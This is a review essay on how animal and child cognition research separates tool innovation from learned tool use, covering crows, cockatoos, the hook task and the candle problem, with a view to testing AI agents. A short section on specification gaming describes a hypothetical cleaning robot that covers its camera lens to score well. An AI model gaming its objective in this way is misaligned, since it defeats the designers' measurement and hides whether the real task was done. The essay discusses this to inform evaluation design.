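# Measuring creative tool repurposing in AI agents with methods from animal and child cognition

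## What separates tool innovation from learned tool use

Tool innovation means making a new tool, or using an old object in a new way, to solve a problem without being shown how. Repurposing is tool innovation that gives an existing object a function other than its usual one, as when someone turns a screw with a coin. Learned tool use means using a tool in a way picked up from demonstration, instruction, training or repeated reward. Innovation and learned use can look the same, so biologists who study birds and apes, and psychologists who study children, have designed experiments to tell them apart. AI agents, software systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, now pose the same problem. When an agent completes a task by using something in its environment in an unusual way, its developers would like to know whether it worked out that use or had encountered it in training.

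### What counts as using a tool

Definitions of tool use go back to the 1960s, and biologists still disagree about them. The usual reference is the definition in Shumaker, Walkup and Beck's 2011 book on animal tool behaviour, which Dani and Ramsey (2025) set out and criticise in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*. Under this definition, a tool must be an object outside the user's body that is either loose or attached but movable. The user must employ it to change the form, position or condition of a target more efficiently, and the target may be another object, another organism or the user itself. The user must also hold and directly manipulate the tool, during use or beforehand, and be responsible for orienting it correctly.

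Dani and Ramsey find that these conditions rest on a relation among a user, a tool and a target. A capuchin monkey that hangs from a pole by its tail is handling an object skilfully, but the pole has no target to act on, so this does not count as tool use. Shumaker and colleagues also meant to exclude rats that press a lever for food, since pressing a lever takes little dexterity or control over an object.

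Under this definition, hunting with a bow is tool use, but hunting with a rifle is classed with nest building because the shooter never handles the bullet. Read literally, the definition also excludes a gorilla that checks the depth of a stream with a stick, because the gorilla alters nothing. A more important omission for distinguishing innovation from learned use is that the definition sets no conditions on how the user acquired the behavior. This omission is deliberate, and Dani and Ramsey describe a long effort to separate the classification of tool use from the psychology of the user. They also cite a reason to be cautious about inferring intelligence from tool use. In 2011, Teschke and colleagues compared woodpecker finches that use tools with finches that do not, on problems meant to resemble the tool users' natural tasks. The tool users did better on one general learning task but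 on none of the tests of physical understanding.

Tool manufacture means altering an object so that it will serve as a tool, and it can be as routine as tool use. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans* (Laumer, Call and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes stereotyped manufacture from innovative manufacture, which covers making a familiar tool from a new material, altering a familiar type of tool for a new purpose, and inventing a new type of tool.

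### One act, four routes

A bird can use a thin stick to reach through a narrow opening and move food to where its beak can get it. Researchers have seen birds come to do this, or something very close to it, through inheritance, rewarded practice, invention and copying.

New Caledonian crows inherit at least the beginnings of tool use. Kenward, Weir and colleagues (2006), in *Development of tool use in New Caledonian crows*, reared four chicks by hand. Two regularly watched their human foster parent fetch food with a twig, and the other two never saw anyone use a tool. All four began using twigs to get food at similar ages. Inherited tool use can still be flexible. Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, argue against dividing tool use into instinctive and flexible kinds. They cite five young woodpecker finches, another species that inherits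 stick use. These birds developed an upward levering movement that suited an artificial tree trunk but would have been useless in the wild.

Carrion crows do not habitually use tools, but they can be trained to. In *Learned precision tool use in carrion crows*, Moll, Würzler and Nieder (2025) taught three crows that had never used tools to retrieve a food pellet from the far end of a flat transparent box with a 13-centimetre stick. A trainer first shaped the behaviour by rewarding successive steps towards it: holding the stick in the beak, putting it into a hand-held tube and then into the box, and moving a pellet with it. This took 22 to 28 sessions of roughly 30 to 90 minutes. An automated apparatus then replaced the trainer, and the crows practised for 19 to 25 more sessions, more than 9,000 trials in all, with the pellet as their only feedback.

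The crows became very good at using the stick. Early on they swept the pellet back and forth and sometimes knocked it off the table. By the end their movements were shorter and more consistent, and each bird had its own style. Two always slid the pellet out on the right, while the third usually matched the side to the pellet's position. When the stick slipped past the pellet, the crows regained control within a few tenths of a second. When the feeder occasionally failed to deliver a pellet, the crow usually put the stick back without inserting it.

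By the last session, the carrion crows' tool use was skilled, individual and self-correcting, and they withheld it when there was nothing to fetch. The trainer had used rewards to teach them, step by step, that a stick can move a pellet, but they worked out for themselves how to do it well. Moll and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone (learning from reward) can produce skilled tool use in such birds, and their data support this for the handling of the stick. The experiment had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether a carrion crow would ever have started using the stick unaided. Moll and colleagues think that the initial understanding of objects as possible tools rarely arises spontaneously.

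The parrot best known for inventing a tool is Figaro, a captive male Goffin's cockatoo described by Auersperg, Szabo and colleagues in *Spontaneous innovation in tool manufacture and use in a Goffin’s cockatoo* (2012). He cut long splinters out of a wooden beam, trimmed them as needed and used them to rake in food and toys he could not otherwise reach. The case for calling this invention rested partly on his species. Nobody then knew of wild Goffin's cockatoos using tools, and their curved beaks make it hard to hold a stick pointing forwards. Fieldworkers have since found some wild Goffin's cockatoos making and using sets of tools. Colbourne and Auersperg still reject inheritance as the explanation, because only some individuals do it, their techniques differ, and the species has no bodily adaptation for it. That seems the better reading, but a claim of invention evidently depends on background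 knowledge that can change. Calling the behaviour invention also doesn't explain the mental process that produced it. Alex Kacelnik, one of the biologists on the 2012 paper, acknowledged in the University of Oxford's *Cockatoo 'can make its own tools'* (2012) that the team was still struggling to identify the thinking behind it.

Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues (2014), in *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos*, then tested whether other cockatoos could learn from Figaro. They first gave twelve birds 15 minutes each with a nut in a transparent box and five wooden strips, again about 13 centimetres long. None got the nut. Six then watched Figaro rake it out, while the other six saw "ghost" demonstrations, in which a hidden magnet moved either the stick or the nut. By their fifth session, all three males who had watched Figaro were fetching the nut with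 a stick. The three females who had watched him never managed it, and neither did any bird in the ghost group.

The males learned from Figaro but used a different technique. Figaro raked the nut, adjusting the tip of the stick as the nut moved, while the males laid the stick on the floor and flicked the nut out sideways. Auersperg and colleagues think the males copied the result but found their own movements for reaching it, which psychologists call emulation.

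Two of these males went on to a harder test, with a block of larch wood in place of the ready-made sticks. One, Kiwi, failed for five sessions, then succeeded after one session of watching Figaro make a tool. The other, Dolittle, split off a usable splinter in his fourth session without a demonstration. Dolittle had apparently learned to use a stick by copying but worked out how to make one himself. However, all the birds shared an aviary with Figaro, and the researchers could not rule out that he had played with tools in front of them.

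### Working back from the act to its origin

The act alone does not show whether the subject invented it or learned it, so the evidence has to come from the subject's history. *Examining the mechanisms underlying the acquisition of animal tool behaviour* (Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2020) recommends starting with a baseline test, in which researchers give subjects who have never encountered the behaviour all the materials and the opportunity to perform it, but no demonstration. If even one subject performs the act, copying is not necessary for it.

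Bandini and colleagues say a fair baseline should last at least twice as long as any later condition with demonstrations, because learning alone is slower. They found studies that did the reverse, for example by allowing two hours alone and ten hours with social information. If a keeper remembers seeing a behaviour, the researchers would also treat it as already known to the animal. They concede that no baseline test is free of hints, since placing a stick beside a box of food already draws attention to the stick.

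An animal that succeeds at baseline may have inherited the behaviour or discovered it individually. To find out which, researchers look at how the behaviour develops across the species. According to Colbourne and Auersperg, the standard sign of an inherited specialisation is that the behaviour appears at a particular stage of growth, given suitable materials, even in animals kept apart from others of their species. The four hand-reared crows fit that pattern, but Figaro does not.

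Trial and error is harder to classify because it can lead to either innovation or learned tool use. Carr, Kendal and Flynn (2016), in *Eureka!*, list it as a recognised source of innovation, alongside accident, insight, recombining known behaviours and applying a known behaviour to a new function. They add that these sources may produce very similar end products. But the carrion crows were also taught through repeated reward. The workable boundary lies between a subject's first success and its later ones. If an untrained animal discovers by chance how to use a stick, its first retrieval is an innovation. By the twentieth, it has been rewarded many times and is showing learned tool use. One success may be a fluke, so an experimenter also needs the later trials, but these test whether the animal can repeat the behaviour rather than whether it innovated.

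### Designing a new tool and using an old one

Tool innovation is usually defined as designing new tools or using old tools in new ways. Rawlings (2022), in *After a decade of tool innovation, what comes next?*, suspects that these are separate skills, which may develop differently as children grow up.

Experience with an object can make it harder to see a new use for it because its usual use comes to mind, an effect called functional fixedness. Children have no usual use in mind for a material they have never seen. Making a tool, by contrast, requires planning and causal reasoning, which improve over childhood. Growing older might therefore help children design tools while partly hindering their re-use of familiar ones, though this remains a conjecture. Rawlings calls for studies that compare the two skills, and notes that most existing tasks test only the re-use of old objects.

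A task can test different skills depending on who takes it. In the hook task, a child must bend a pipe cleaner to lift a small bucket out of a tube. A child who knows pipe cleaners from nursery crafts is putting a familiar object to a new use, but Rawlings observes that the pipe cleaner itself is a new tool in communities that don't have them.

Tool innovation and learned tool use both differ from the ability to carry out the work. *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* reports that children can make a working tool after a demonstration from about age three and begin to do so spontaneously at about five. Heinke and Osiurak (2017), in *Looking for intoolligence*, treat making and using a tool as independent cognitive steps. An overall score for "tool innovation" could hide a failure in any of these abilities.

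### New to whom

Biologists often call a behaviour an innovation only if it is new to a whole population, while others require only that it be new to the individual who produces it. Carr and colleagues use the second definition, partly because an experimenter who sets an unfamiliar task can check what a subject has seen, whereas it takes years of watching to establish that nobody in a population has ever done something.

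A behavior can meet one of these standards but not the other. Bandini and colleagues describe captive chimpanzees that had no experience of retrieving floating food but used sticks to scoop bread out of water. Wild chimpanzees already scoop this way, so the behavior was not new to the species, but each captive chimpanzee that did it unprompted had found the solution for itself. Bandini and colleagues call such cases re-innovations. Kiwi is the opposite case, because he learned a behavior that Figaro had invented and helped it spread through the aviary.

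Whether an innovation spreads matters a great deal to the study of culture, but it reveals little about what one individual can work out. The individual standard is the right one for that, and it is also the one to apply to an AI model. Applying it to a language model is harder because the model's history includes an enormous amount of human writing, which may describe a tool use that the model has never carried out.

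### Affordances and specification gaming

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. An affordance is an action that an object's properties make possible for a given agent, so it depends on the agent as well as the object. Colbourne and Auersperg explain that a New Caledonian crow can aim a straight stick precisely, while a kea, a New Zealand parrot, cannot hold the same stick straight in its beak. Affordances exist whether or not anyone has noticed them, and tool innovation consists largely of noticing one and acting on it.

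Task designers can also overlook affordances. When the three cockatoos flicked the nut sideways out of the box, Auersperg and colleagues attributed the trick to the smooth, slippery floor and the wider gaps along the bottom of the grid, neither of which was present in Figaro's original setting. Figaro had demonstrated raking, but the box also allowed levering. If the experimenters had not foreseen this, levering was an unintended affordance, one that the designer of an object, task or environment did not plan for. This was not a problem, because the birds were supposed to get the nut.

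Specification gaming happens when an agent satisfies a task's stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for how little dirt its camera detects could cover the lens.

The robot's trick depends on a badly chosen score, but a bad score does no harm until the agent finds an action that exploits it. Here the robot can use its arm and a nearby cloth to cover a lens, a possibility the designer overlooked. Finding an unintended affordance is therefore one ingredient of specification gaming, but it is harmless in many other settings, where the unplanned use also serves the designer's purpose. The robot could have learned the trick because its training accidentally rewarded covering the lens, picked it up from a description in text, or worked it out on the spot. Correcting the reward or deleting the description can fix a learned trick, but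 a robot that can work out such tricks for itself may find another.

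## Children who must make a tool they have not seen

Psychologists most often use the hook task to test whether a child can work out a tool rather than remember one. *Making tools isn't child's play* (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011) adapted the task for children from a problem solved by Betty, a New Caledonian crow who bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Most children under eight fail it, although they use everyday tools well and readily copy new ones. Much of the later research tries to explain this gap.

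### The hook task

Cutting, Apperly and Beck (2011) describe a typical procedure in *Why do children lack the flexibility to innovate tools?* A transparent plastic tube, 22 centimetres tall and 4 centimetres wide at the mouth, stands upright on a cardboard base. At the bottom is a small bucket with a wire handle and a sticker inside. The experimenter tells the child that they can keep the sticker if they get it out, then produces a straight pipe cleaner and a piece of string, each 29 centimetres long, and says that these may help. The string is a distractor. To pass, the child must bend the pipe cleaner into a hook and lift the bucket out with it within one minute. During that minute, the experimenter gives neutral encouragement but no feedback.

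If the minute runs out, the experimenter says "watch this" and bends one end of another pipe cleaner into a hook. The child then tries again but isn't given the experimenter's hook, so they still have to make their own. This step is a demonstration control, which checks that the subject can carry out the solution once they have been shown it. If a child fails before the demonstration and succeeds after it, clumsiness, boredom or confusion about the goal probably didn't cause the failure. The later success counts as learned tool use, since the child has just watched someone make the tool.

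The researchers control only what children see of the task itself. Teachers ask pupils not to tell their classmates how the game works, and Cutting and colleagues excluded a child who had watched another child play. But the researchers do not check whether a child has already seen hooks, for example on coat pegs or fishing rods, and they expected all their pupils to have used pipe cleaners in school crafts. A child who passes may be applying a familiar shape to a new problem. That is still tool innovation, but children can differ in prior exposure, meaning anything a subject encountered before the test that could supply the solution.

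### Recognising a hook, making one and copying one

Beck and colleagues first let four- to seven-year-olds choose between a hooked pipe cleaner and a straight one. Even the four-year-olds chose the hook more often than chance would predict. It is therefore unlikely that children fail the full task because they think a straight pipe cleaner would work.

In the second experiment, children had to make the tool from a straight pipe cleaner, and could also use string and some small matchsticks. Three- to five-year-olds rarely made anything that worked. Beck, Cutting and colleagues (2014), in *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?*, report success rates of 7 per cent for four- to five-year-olds and 36 per cent for five- to six-year-olds. Fewer than half of the seven-year-olds succeeded, but every adult in a comparison group did. Most of the adults bent a hook, and a few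 fixed a matchstick to the pipe cleaner to make an upside-down T. The children who failed then saw the demonstration, and nearly all of them, including three-year-olds, then made and used a hook.

The third experiment tested whether children failed because they didn't know how pipe cleaners behave. Before the task, they wound one around a pen and saw that it kept its shape. This practice did not help. So a typical four-year-old can pick out the right tool, and can bend the material correctly after watching someone else, but doesn't come up with the hook alone, even after having a chance to learn that the material bends.

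Beck and colleagues concluded that eight-year-olds perform at mature levels, but later data suggest that this overestimates their ability. Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck (2024), in *Children’s limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task*, pooled earlier studies, leaving out children who had seen a ready-made hook, and estimated that half of children solve the hook task at about nine and a half. Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal (2026), in *It’s not who you know*, gave 256 British children aged 7 to 11 (average 9.3) three minutes each to get a sticker out, and 140 of them (55 per cent) did so with a hook. That fits the pooled estimate, although another 70 children got the sticker by other means and so didn't need a hook.

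Success does not rise steadily with age. Beck, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking*, point out a plateau between ages five and eight, when typically a third to a half of children succeed. Something besides age must separate these children from the classmates who fail. The setting may also matter. Lew-Levy, Pope and colleagues (2021), in *Out of the empirical box*, cite a test in an American museum where about half of the four- and five-year-olds solved the task, far more than in British schools. The researchers who ran the test thought that being in a place devoted to exploring might have encouraged the children.

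### Straightening a bent pipe cleaner

The hook task might be hard for reasons specific to that task, so Cutting and colleagues added one that required the opposite action, straightening a pipe cleaner instead of bending one. The tube lay on its side with a pompom and sticker in the middle. The pipe cleaner was folded in half, which made it too short to push the pompom out until the child straightened it.

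In two experiments, 143 children tried both tasks. Of the 68 four- to five-year-olds, 26 solved the unbending task but only 5 solved the hook task. Of the 75 six- to seven-year-olds, 49 solved the unbending task and 28 solved the hook task. The unbending figures are probably a little high, because the folded pipe cleaner sometimes sprang open when a child pushed on it, and the researchers scored every such case as a success. Colbourne and colleagues estimate that half of children can solve the unbending task at about age seven, two and a half years earlier than the hook task. So the difficulty extends beyond hooks, but it depends a good deal on the shape children have to make.

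### Explanations that have not held up

Children might fail because they get stuck on their first idea, which psychologists call perseveration. If so, a child who had just bent a pipe cleaner should find it harder to straighten one, but the order of the two tasks made no difference. Cutting and colleagues also counted the children who put only one object into the tube and kept at it for the whole minute. In the first experiment, 12 of the 41 children who failed the hook task did this. In the second, 24 of the 41 younger children who failed did, against 4 of the 28 older ones. Perseveration may therefore hold back many of the younger children, but most of the older ones who failed did try something else. They rarely altered the materials, though. In the first experiment, only about a fifth of the children who failed the hook task bent or combined them. Beck and colleagues describe later experiments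 that made children wait before starting, or prompted them at intervals to switch strategy, but neither change helped.

Children might also fail because they think they aren't allowed to change an adult's materials. To test this, Cutting and colleagues had a puppet supply the materials. The experimenter told half the children that the puppet had things that could help them, and the other half that it had things they could make something with. Among the six- to seven-year-olds, 12 of the 25 who heard "make something" solved the hook task, compared with 8 of the 23 who didn't. Among the younger children, it was 2 of 22 compared with 1 of 22. Neither difference was statistically significant. A modest benefit could go undetected in groups this small, but about half of the older children and nearly all of the younger ones failed even when invited to make something, so permission can't be the main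 obstacle.

The plateau between five and eight let Beck and colleagues look for the missing skill in another way, by comparing children of similar ages who passed and failed. They started with divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. Forty children aged five to seven turned blank circles into as many different drawings as they could, and listed things to do with a brick and a blanket. Nineteen solved the hook task, but neither the number of drawings nor the number of uses predicted which ones. Lew-Levy and colleagues asked children in the Republic of Congo what they could do with a pipe cleaner, and also found no correlation between the range of a child's answers and making a hook. Listing uses for an object and putting it to a new use seem to be different abilities, at least in children.

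Beck and colleagues next gave 43 six- to eight-year-olds tests of executive function, the mental skills used to hold information in mind, suppress an unhelpful action and switch between tasks. Twenty children solved the hook task, and again none of these measures predicted which ones would, but vocabulary did. The successful children averaged 74.5 on a test of matching words to pictures, and the others averaged 64.6. Beck and colleagues had included this test as a rough measure of general intelligence, so more intelligent children may simply do better at the task. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample was small and only one of the seven predictors tested was significant.

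### Knowing the parts without putting them together

Cutting and colleagues suggested in 2011 that children struggle with the hook task because it is ill-structured. An ill-structured problem lacks information about the start, the goal or the steps between them. In the hook task, the start and the goal are clear, but the child has to work out the steps. Choosing between a hooked and a straight pipe cleaner is a well-structured problem by comparison, because the hook is already made, and four-year-olds do it easily.

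The hook task fits the description of an ill-structured problem, but it is less clear whether this explains why children fail it. If they fail because they lack a general skill for solving such problems, children who do well on ill-structured problems without tools should also do well on the hook task, as Cutting and colleagues predicted. Beck and colleagues tested this in 2016 with the Six Parts Test, which gives a child five minutes to do a little of each of six small jobs, such as counting pictures or sorting beads, without doing two of the same kind in a row. There isn't time to finish the jobs, so the child has to devise a plan. Scores on this test did not predict success with the hook either. The study included 43 children, so the result is evidence against a general skill but does not rule one out.

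In 2014, Nicola Cutting and three colleagues proposed a narrower explanation, that children may have the pieces of knowledge they need but fail to put them together. A child who failed to make a hook unaided was shown a finished one. If the child still failed after another 30 seconds, the experimenter bent one while the child watched. Beck and colleagues report how 53 of these children, whom they later retested, did on this task. None of the 28 younger children, aged four to five, made a working hook unaided. After seeing a finished hook, 32 per cent had succeeded, and after watching the bending, 68 per cent. For the 25 older children, aged five to six, the cumulative figures at the same three stages were 16, 52 and 76 per cent.

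Some children who couldn't think of a hook could make one as soon as they saw one, while others needed to watch the bending. Between a quarter and a third never succeeded, a larger share than in most of these studies. The demonstration control doesn't show whether those children lacked the idea or the ability to carry it out.

There is some evidence that a child needs both to practise bending and to see a hook. Whalley, Cutting and Beck (2017), in *The effect of prior experience on children's tool innovation*, report that five- and six-year-olds in the 2014 research did better if they had done both than if they had only seen a hook. The finding is not entirely secure, because Beck and colleagues say practice made no difference among the children they retested.

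### Using a hook before making one

Betty had access to a ready-made hook before she made her own, and Whalley and colleagues wanted to know whether similar experience would help children. In their first study, half the children began with two pipe cleaners, one hooked and one straight, and used the hook to fetch the sticker. They then repeated the task with only a straight pipe cleaner. The other half had only the straight pipe cleaner from the start. A third study compared using a hook with only seeing one, either before the first attempt or after a failed attempt.

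| What the child had met | Aged 4–5: made a hook | Aged 6–7: made a hook |
|---|---|---|
| No hook (first study, first trial) | 0 of 13 | 9 of 15 |
| Used a hook (first study, first trial) | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Used a hook before trying (third study) | 17 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Used a hook after failing (third study) | 15 of 23 | 22 of 24 |
| Saw a hook before trying (third study) | 7 of 23 | 17 of 24 |
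| Saw a hook after failing (third study) | 14 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

The "after failing" rows include a few children who succeeded at their first attempt and so didn't need the help. Using a hook helped the younger children a lot, and seeing one beforehand helped them much less. In a second study, Whalley and colleagues tested whether it mattered that children had chosen the hook over a straight pipe cleaner. The choice apparently didn't matter, since children who had only a hook to use did not do significantly worse.

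Most of these children bent a pipe cleaner into a hook although nobody had shown them how, which suggests that they could find the steps once they knew the shape. Whalley and colleagues conclude that the hardest part is realising that the job needs a hook. Colbourne and colleagues cite a result that counts against this view. Children still do poorly when they are given ready-made hooks that are too big for the tube or have a curl at the end, which suggests that reshaping is itself difficult. The children in one of those experiments were three to five years old, so the youngest may lack both the idea of a hook and the ability to make one, while slightly older children may lack mainly the idea.

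A child who makes a hook after using one got the shape from someone else but worked out how to make it alone. Such cases fall between innovation and learned tool use, so Colbourne and colleagues left them out of their pooled figures.

Children also remember what they learn from these demonstrations. When the same experimenter returned to the children from the 2014 research after three months, 71 per cent of the younger group and 68 per cent of the older group made a hook without any help. Beck and colleagues had no untrained group to compare them with, but those rates are far above those seen in untrained children of that age. In a separate test, five- to six-year-olds almost always succeeded with a tube of a different shape and a pipe cleaner of a different colour and size. But the lesson did not carry over when 146 children aged four to seven learned to make a hook from a pipe cleaner and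 then had to build one from wooden dowels, or the reverse. Changing the material might therefore let an experimenter test innovation twice in the same children, but waiting a few months or repainting the apparatus would not be enough.

### Children who did not grow up with pipe cleaners

The children in all these studies grew up surrounded by manufactured goods. In 2014, Nielsen and colleagues gave the hook task to three- to five-year-old Bushman children in South Africa, whose communities rely more on handmade toys. None of the 24 made a hook from a straight pipe cleaner, and they did no better or worse than children in urban Australia. Lew-Levy and colleagues thought such comparisons might be unfair because a child who has never seen a pipe cleaner must work out what it is as well as what to do with it. This could hide any advantage children get from making their own toys.

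To find out, they tested children aged 4 to 12 in two villages in the Republic of Congo. The children were BaYaka, who live largely by foraging, and Bondongo, who fish and farm. In one village, the researchers gave each child two pipe cleaners a fortnight before the test and two more a week later. These children readily found uses for them. On walks through the village, a researcher recorded 136 sightings of pipe cleaners. Nearly all were bent or twisted, some into headbands or bracelets, and four into a toy gun.

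In the hook task, however, familiarity did not help. Only 1 of 67 BaYaka children in the village where pipe cleaners were familiar made a working hook in three minutes, compared with 2 of 61 in the village where they were new. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because with only three successes among 128 children, the study could have detected only a very large benefit. Thirty-seven BaYaka children touched neither the tube nor the materials, apparently because the test situation made them shy. Excluding them did not change the results, but some of the children who did take part may also have been uneasy. Lew-Levy and colleagues point out that children in these villages learn mostly by joining in with others and have little experience of an adult sitting them down to solve a puzzle.

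The Bondongo children did better, with 8 of 57 making a hook. Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that Bondongo children know hooks from line fishing, whereas BaYaka children are more used to fishing with dams. That would fit the finding that children who know they need a hook can often make one. But the researchers had not predicted this difference, and the groups also had different testers. A Bondongo research assistant tested the Bondongo children, while two of the paper's authors tested the BaYaka.

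### Two tools at once

Colbourne and colleagues removed tool making from the problem. Their "sticker slide" is a clear box with a prize ball on a small platform inside. The child can knock the ball off by pushing a thin straw through a small hole, but only while a hinged gate is open. To open the gate, the child has to push a sturdy wooden rod in at the bottom. In the sequential version, the gate stays open, so the child can use the rod first and then the straw. In the concurrent version, a piece of sponge stops the gate from staying open by itself, so the child has to hold it open with the rod in one hand while using the straw with the other.

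The team tested 98 children from three school years, giving them up to three minutes for each version. Among children aged about five, 16 per cent solved the sequential version and none solved the concurrent version. The figures were 60 and 34 per cent at about seven, and 77 and 43 per cent at about nine. So children can struggle badly even when both tools are ready to use. Colbourne and colleagues think the common difficulty is imagining a spatial relation between objects that does not exist yet, such as a hook under a handle or a rod holding back a gate. This would also help to explain the earlier finding that children do better when they can make a tool by adding or removing pieces than when they must reshape a wire.

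The demonstration control gave different results at different ages. All 18 nine-year-olds who needed a demonstration solved the puzzle by themselves afterwards, so they had probably lacked only the idea. Of the 32 five-year-olds who saw the demonstration, 8 then needed a hint and 13 needed physical help with one of the tools. Colbourne and colleagues accept that the difficulty of controlling two tools at once may partly explain why the five-year-olds scored zero on the concurrent version.

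Of the children who were given the sequential version first, 35 per cent later solved the concurrent one, compared with 15 per cent of those who started with the concurrent version. Solving or watching the hook task had not helped children with unbending, but here both versions used the same apparatus, and some children had already discovered that the gate opens.

### Exploring and talking

If children mainly lack the idea, playing with the materials or thinking aloud might help them find it. *Can object exploration or explanation-generation facilitate innovative problem-solving?* (Neilson, Cutting and Tecwyn, 2026) tested this with 83 children aged five to seven. For a minute before the hook task, one group played with the pipe cleaner and string to find out how they could use them, another group told the experimenter how they might use them, and the rest tidied up. The children then had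 five minutes for the task. As they worked, the experimenter asked the explaining group why things happened and the other children only what happened.

The preparation made no noticeable difference to success rates, which were 46 per cent after exploring, 48 per cent after explaining and 50 per cent after tidying up. A statistical comparison gave moderate evidence for no effect, though a small benefit remains possible. The same preparation also did not help in a second task, in which children had to drop heavy balls into water to raise a floating token.

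The children's spontaneous behaviour was more closely related to success. Those who solved the hook task spent about 12 per cent of their time making or adjusting a tool, compared with about 1 per cent for those who failed. Unsuccessful children spent 38 per cent of their time wiggling things in the tube, compared with 14 per cent for successful children. Ideas and plans made up 27 per cent of successful children's remarks and 17 per cent of the others'. Some of this is close to circular, since a child who has thought of a hook will spend time making one and have a plan to talk about. In the group that explored first, children who later succeeded had handled the materials for 44 seconds of the preparatory minute, compared with 28 seconds for those who later failed. Success can't have caused this difference, because the exploration came before the task, but more able or more interested children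 might both explore more and succeed more.

The recordings also suggest that thinking of a hook in a flash of insight is not always enough to succeed. Cutting and colleagues had favoured insight as the explanation because most successful children put a working tool into the tube either straight away or after one failed try. Neilson and colleagues found that some children made a hook and still failed, often because it was too large for the tube, while successful children spent longer refining theirs.

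The five-minute limit also made a difference. Successful children took 111 seconds on average, and none had more than 300 seconds, so at least a fifth of them must have succeeded after the first minute. The usual procedure would have recorded those children as failures.

### Solutions the experimenters did not plan

Children also get the sticker out in ways the experimenters did not intend. Of the 256 children Rawlings and colleagues tested, 60 dragged the bucket up without making a hook, and another 10 improvised something else, such as a pincer. Rawlings and colleagues counted all 70 as successes but recorded the method each child used. Other teams were stricter. In their second study, Whalley and colleagues dropped nine children who had retrieved the bucket without making a tool, leaving 51. In Congo, 11 children made a hook, while 13 wedged an unaltered pipe cleaner or string into the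 basket and pulled it out, which Lew-Levy and colleagues did not count as innovation. Colbourne and colleagues excluded seven children who got the ball out by such means as shaking the box or throwing things, and they added a crosspiece to the rod after three children tried to throw it inside.

These decisions are reasonable for a study of tool making, since a child who wedges a straight pipe cleaner into a basket hasn't made anything. But the child has found an unintended affordance and used it to solve the problem, so a researcher interested in that ability would lose some of the best data by making the same decisions. In the sample that Rawlings and colleagues tested, 82 per cent of the children got the sticker, but only 55 per cent did so by making a hook. Older children were also more likely than younger ones to bend a hook instead of dragging the bucket, so counting only hooks makes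 the improvement with age look steeper.

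## Using a familiar object for a new purpose

A child who drags the bucket up with a straight pipe cleaner has found a new use for an object without reshaping it. Psychologists were studying this kind of repurposing long before anyone gave children the hook task. They set problems that people could solve only by using a familiar object for something other than its usual purpose, and found that the layout of the materials could make the same problem easy or hard.

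### The candle problem

The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker described the best-known of these problems in 1945. People get candles, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix a candle to a vertical surface so that it can burn. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the surface and stand the candle on it. According to a thesis by Preis, Duncker's own version had three candles, several small boxes and a door.

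Some of Duncker's subjects received the box full of tacks, while others received the box and the tacks separately. German and Defeyter (2000) recount in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* that people with the full box were less likely to use it as a platform, and slower when they did. Later experimenters got the same result. Both groups had the same objects and the same goal, but only one group saw the box used as a container. Someone who needs a platform is looking for something flat and sturdy, but a box full of tacks probably brings to mind the properties of a container, such as opening and shutting.

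Adults find the problem hard. Rawlings cites a 2004 study in which about 75 per cent of American adults failed it. The failure rate alone doesn't measure how much of the difficulty is due to functional fixedness, because people might fail for many other reasons. To measure that, an experimenter has to compare how people do with the full box and with the empty one.

### Five-year-olds with a full box

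German and Defeyter predicted that young children would be less prone to fixedness, even though they are generally bad at ignoring whatever is most obvious. In earlier research, children had heard about objects made for one purpose and now used for another, such as a bug trap that someone uses to collect raindrops. Adults mostly say that such an object is for trapping bugs, but five-year-olds chose the new use as often as the original one. German and Defeyter therefore thought that seeing a box hold things might not stop five-year-olds from using it in another way.

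One experiment tested whether sixty children aged five, six and seven would use a familiar object for a new purpose. Each child was asked to help a toy bear, 10 centimetres tall, reach a toy lion on a shelf 30 centimetres up. The child could use four building blocks, a wooden box and some unhelpful things such as a ball and a coin. A tower of blocks was tall enough only if it stood on the upturned box. Half of the children found the other objects inside the box, and half found them beside it. If a child stopped without having tried the box, the experimenter asked whether the bear could use anything else.

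Seven-year-olds who used the box took an average of 29 seconds when it was empty and 115 seconds when it was full. Five-year-olds took 56 and 45 seconds respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups were very small, and only four seven-year-olds used the full box. Defeyter and German found a much clearer pattern when they repeated the experiment with 100 children aged five and seven. Filling the box cut the older children's success rate from 89 to 18 per cent but barely changed the younger children's, which was 65 per cent with the empty box and 64 per cent with the full one.

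In the larger experiment, the experimenter pointed to the box and named it as one of the bear's things, in case older children took the full box for packaging they weren't supposed to use. The inconvenience of emptying the box probably doesn't explain the older children's difficulty either, because the five-year-olds also had to empty it and it didn't hold them back.

### Objects that no child had seen before

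Seven-year-olds are more fixed than five-year-olds on using a box as a container, possibly because they have had two more years of seeing boxes used that way. Defeyter and German (2003), in *Acquiring an understanding of design*, tested this explanation using the same problem with familiar objects and then with objects they had invented.

Children had to push a soft toy out of the middle of a transparent tube with something long and thin. In the first experiment, each child could choose from six objects, including a pencil and a straw. Either the pencil or the straw was long enough to work and the other was too short, and the researchers varied which was longer from child to child. In the function-shown condition, the experimenter wrote a name with the pencil and drank through the straw, then left the pencil in a holder on its pad and the straw in its cup. In the baseline condition, the experimenter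 put out the same objects without comment, keeping the pencil away from the pad and the straw away from the cup.

The second experiment replaced the pencil and straw with two unfamiliar sticks. One stick lit up coloured lights when the experimenter stood it in a glass holder, and the other sounded a tone when the experimenter pushed it into a hole in a grey box. Each experiment had 120 children, with 20 in each combination of age and condition. Defeyter and German recorded which object each child tried first.

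| Task and measure | Usual function | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box task, 60 children: used the box | Shown | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| | Not shown | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| Box task, 100 children: used the box | Shown | 64% | – | 18% |
| | Not shown | 65% | – | 89% |
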